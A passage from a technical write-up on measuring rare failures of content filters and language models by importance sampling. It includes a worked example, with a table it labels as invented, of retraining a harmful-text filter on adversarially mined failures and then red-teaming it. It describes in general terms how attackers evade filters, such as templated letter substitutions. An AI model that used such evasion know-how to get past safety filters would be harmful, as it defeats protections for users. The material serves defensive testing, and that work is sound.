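In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the data into groups, then use importance sampling within each. On a dataset where the classifier's error rate was 0.44%, their method was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling when both used 500 labels, and 4.5 times as efficient when both used 2,500. In one test on medical data, importance sampling without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. Even a 6.3-fold reduction would leave about 370,000 of the 2.35 million posts to label.

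Testing can require even fewer problems when failures are concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models fail at school mathematics problems built from templates. Their program learned which names and numbers tended to cause failures. For one model and template, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. Random sampling needed 1 to 17 times as many problems as their method in most cases, and 156 times as many in the best case. The method gave almost no benefit where failures were widely spread.

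Kim and colleagues drew a share λ of the problems from the original distribution to keep the corrections from becoming too large. This limits the weight of any failure to 1/λ, or 10 if λ is 0.1. Developers of a filter could use the method for attacks that fit a template, such as threats with different letters replaced. It is harder to apply to free text, which has no list of values to search.

Other methods estimate how often a language model itself produces a rare harmful answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating the rate can hide a real danger, while overestimating it can waste effort on a minor one.

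Importance sampling also produces a test set that works for other models. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) chose images to test one classifier and reused them to test two others. The mean squared error of the estimates was at most twice that from a set chosen for the model under test. Reuse works because the probability of choosing each image is known, whereas nobody knows the probability that an attacker would find a particular mined failure. However, the three classifiers were similar, and the method searched only the higher-scoring images, which can miss false negatives.

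### Choosing a weight for the filter with 1,600 failures

The example pool has 500 failures that use the digit trick and 20 from each of 55 other families. Developers could keep 10 of the small families (200 failures) for choosing the weight and another 10 for a final test. From the remaining 36 families, they could hold out 200 failures and train on the other 1,000.

The makers try weights of 0, 1, 5, 25 and 100, with five seeds and the same three learning rates for each. The weight is an average over the pool, and every run uses the same cap on large families. Each run trains on 480,000 examples, counting repeats, so a higher weight means fewer ordinary texts rather than longer training. They set each threshold to block 1% of harmless ordinary posts.

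They also decide in advance to choose the smallest weight that is not clearly worse than the best on the held-out families, and to reject any weight whose classifier blocks more than 10% of harmless look-alikes. **The results in this table are invented.** Each result is an average over the five seeds at that weight's best learning rate.

| Weight | Failures' share of training | Misses, known families | Misses, held-out families | Misses among 2,000 ordinary harmful texts | Harmless look-alikes blocked |
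|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 91% | 3 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 62% | 80% | 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% | 70% | 3 | 7% |
| 25 | 14% | 20% | 66% | 4 | 11% |
| 100 | 38% | 9% | 71% | 6 | 24% |

The original filter missed every one of these failures, so even retraining without them appears to help slightly. This bias comes from testing a model on failures mined against another model.

On held-out families, a weight of 100 does no better than a weight of 5 and blocks over three times as many look-alikes. Testing only on known families would make 100 look like the best weight. Results on the ordinary harmful texts aren't enough to choose a weight, because the difference between 3 and 6 misses out of 2,000 could easily be due to chance.

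That leaves weights of 5 and 25. Texts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so the makers count families rather than texts. Suppose 25 does better than 5 in six of the ten held-out families, which is no evidence of a real difference, and 5 does better than 1 in nine, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. They choose 5, and 25 would have failed the look-alike limit anyway.

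The chosen model misses 72% on the ten families saved for the final test, close to the earlier 70%. The developers then retrain on all 1,600 failures, lowering the weight from 5 to about 3 to keep the failures' share at 3%.

No held-out families remain to test the final model, so its makers pay for a new attack. Attackers spend 12 hours on each model and find 55 failures in the one with weight 0 and 28 in the final one, an average of one every 13 minutes and one every 26 minutes. The final model is harder to fool, at least for these attackers. If the times had been equal, raising the weight further would probably not have helped, since going from 5 to 25 had brought no clear gain on held-out families. In that case, the makers would have done better to look for new kinds of attack to add to the pool.
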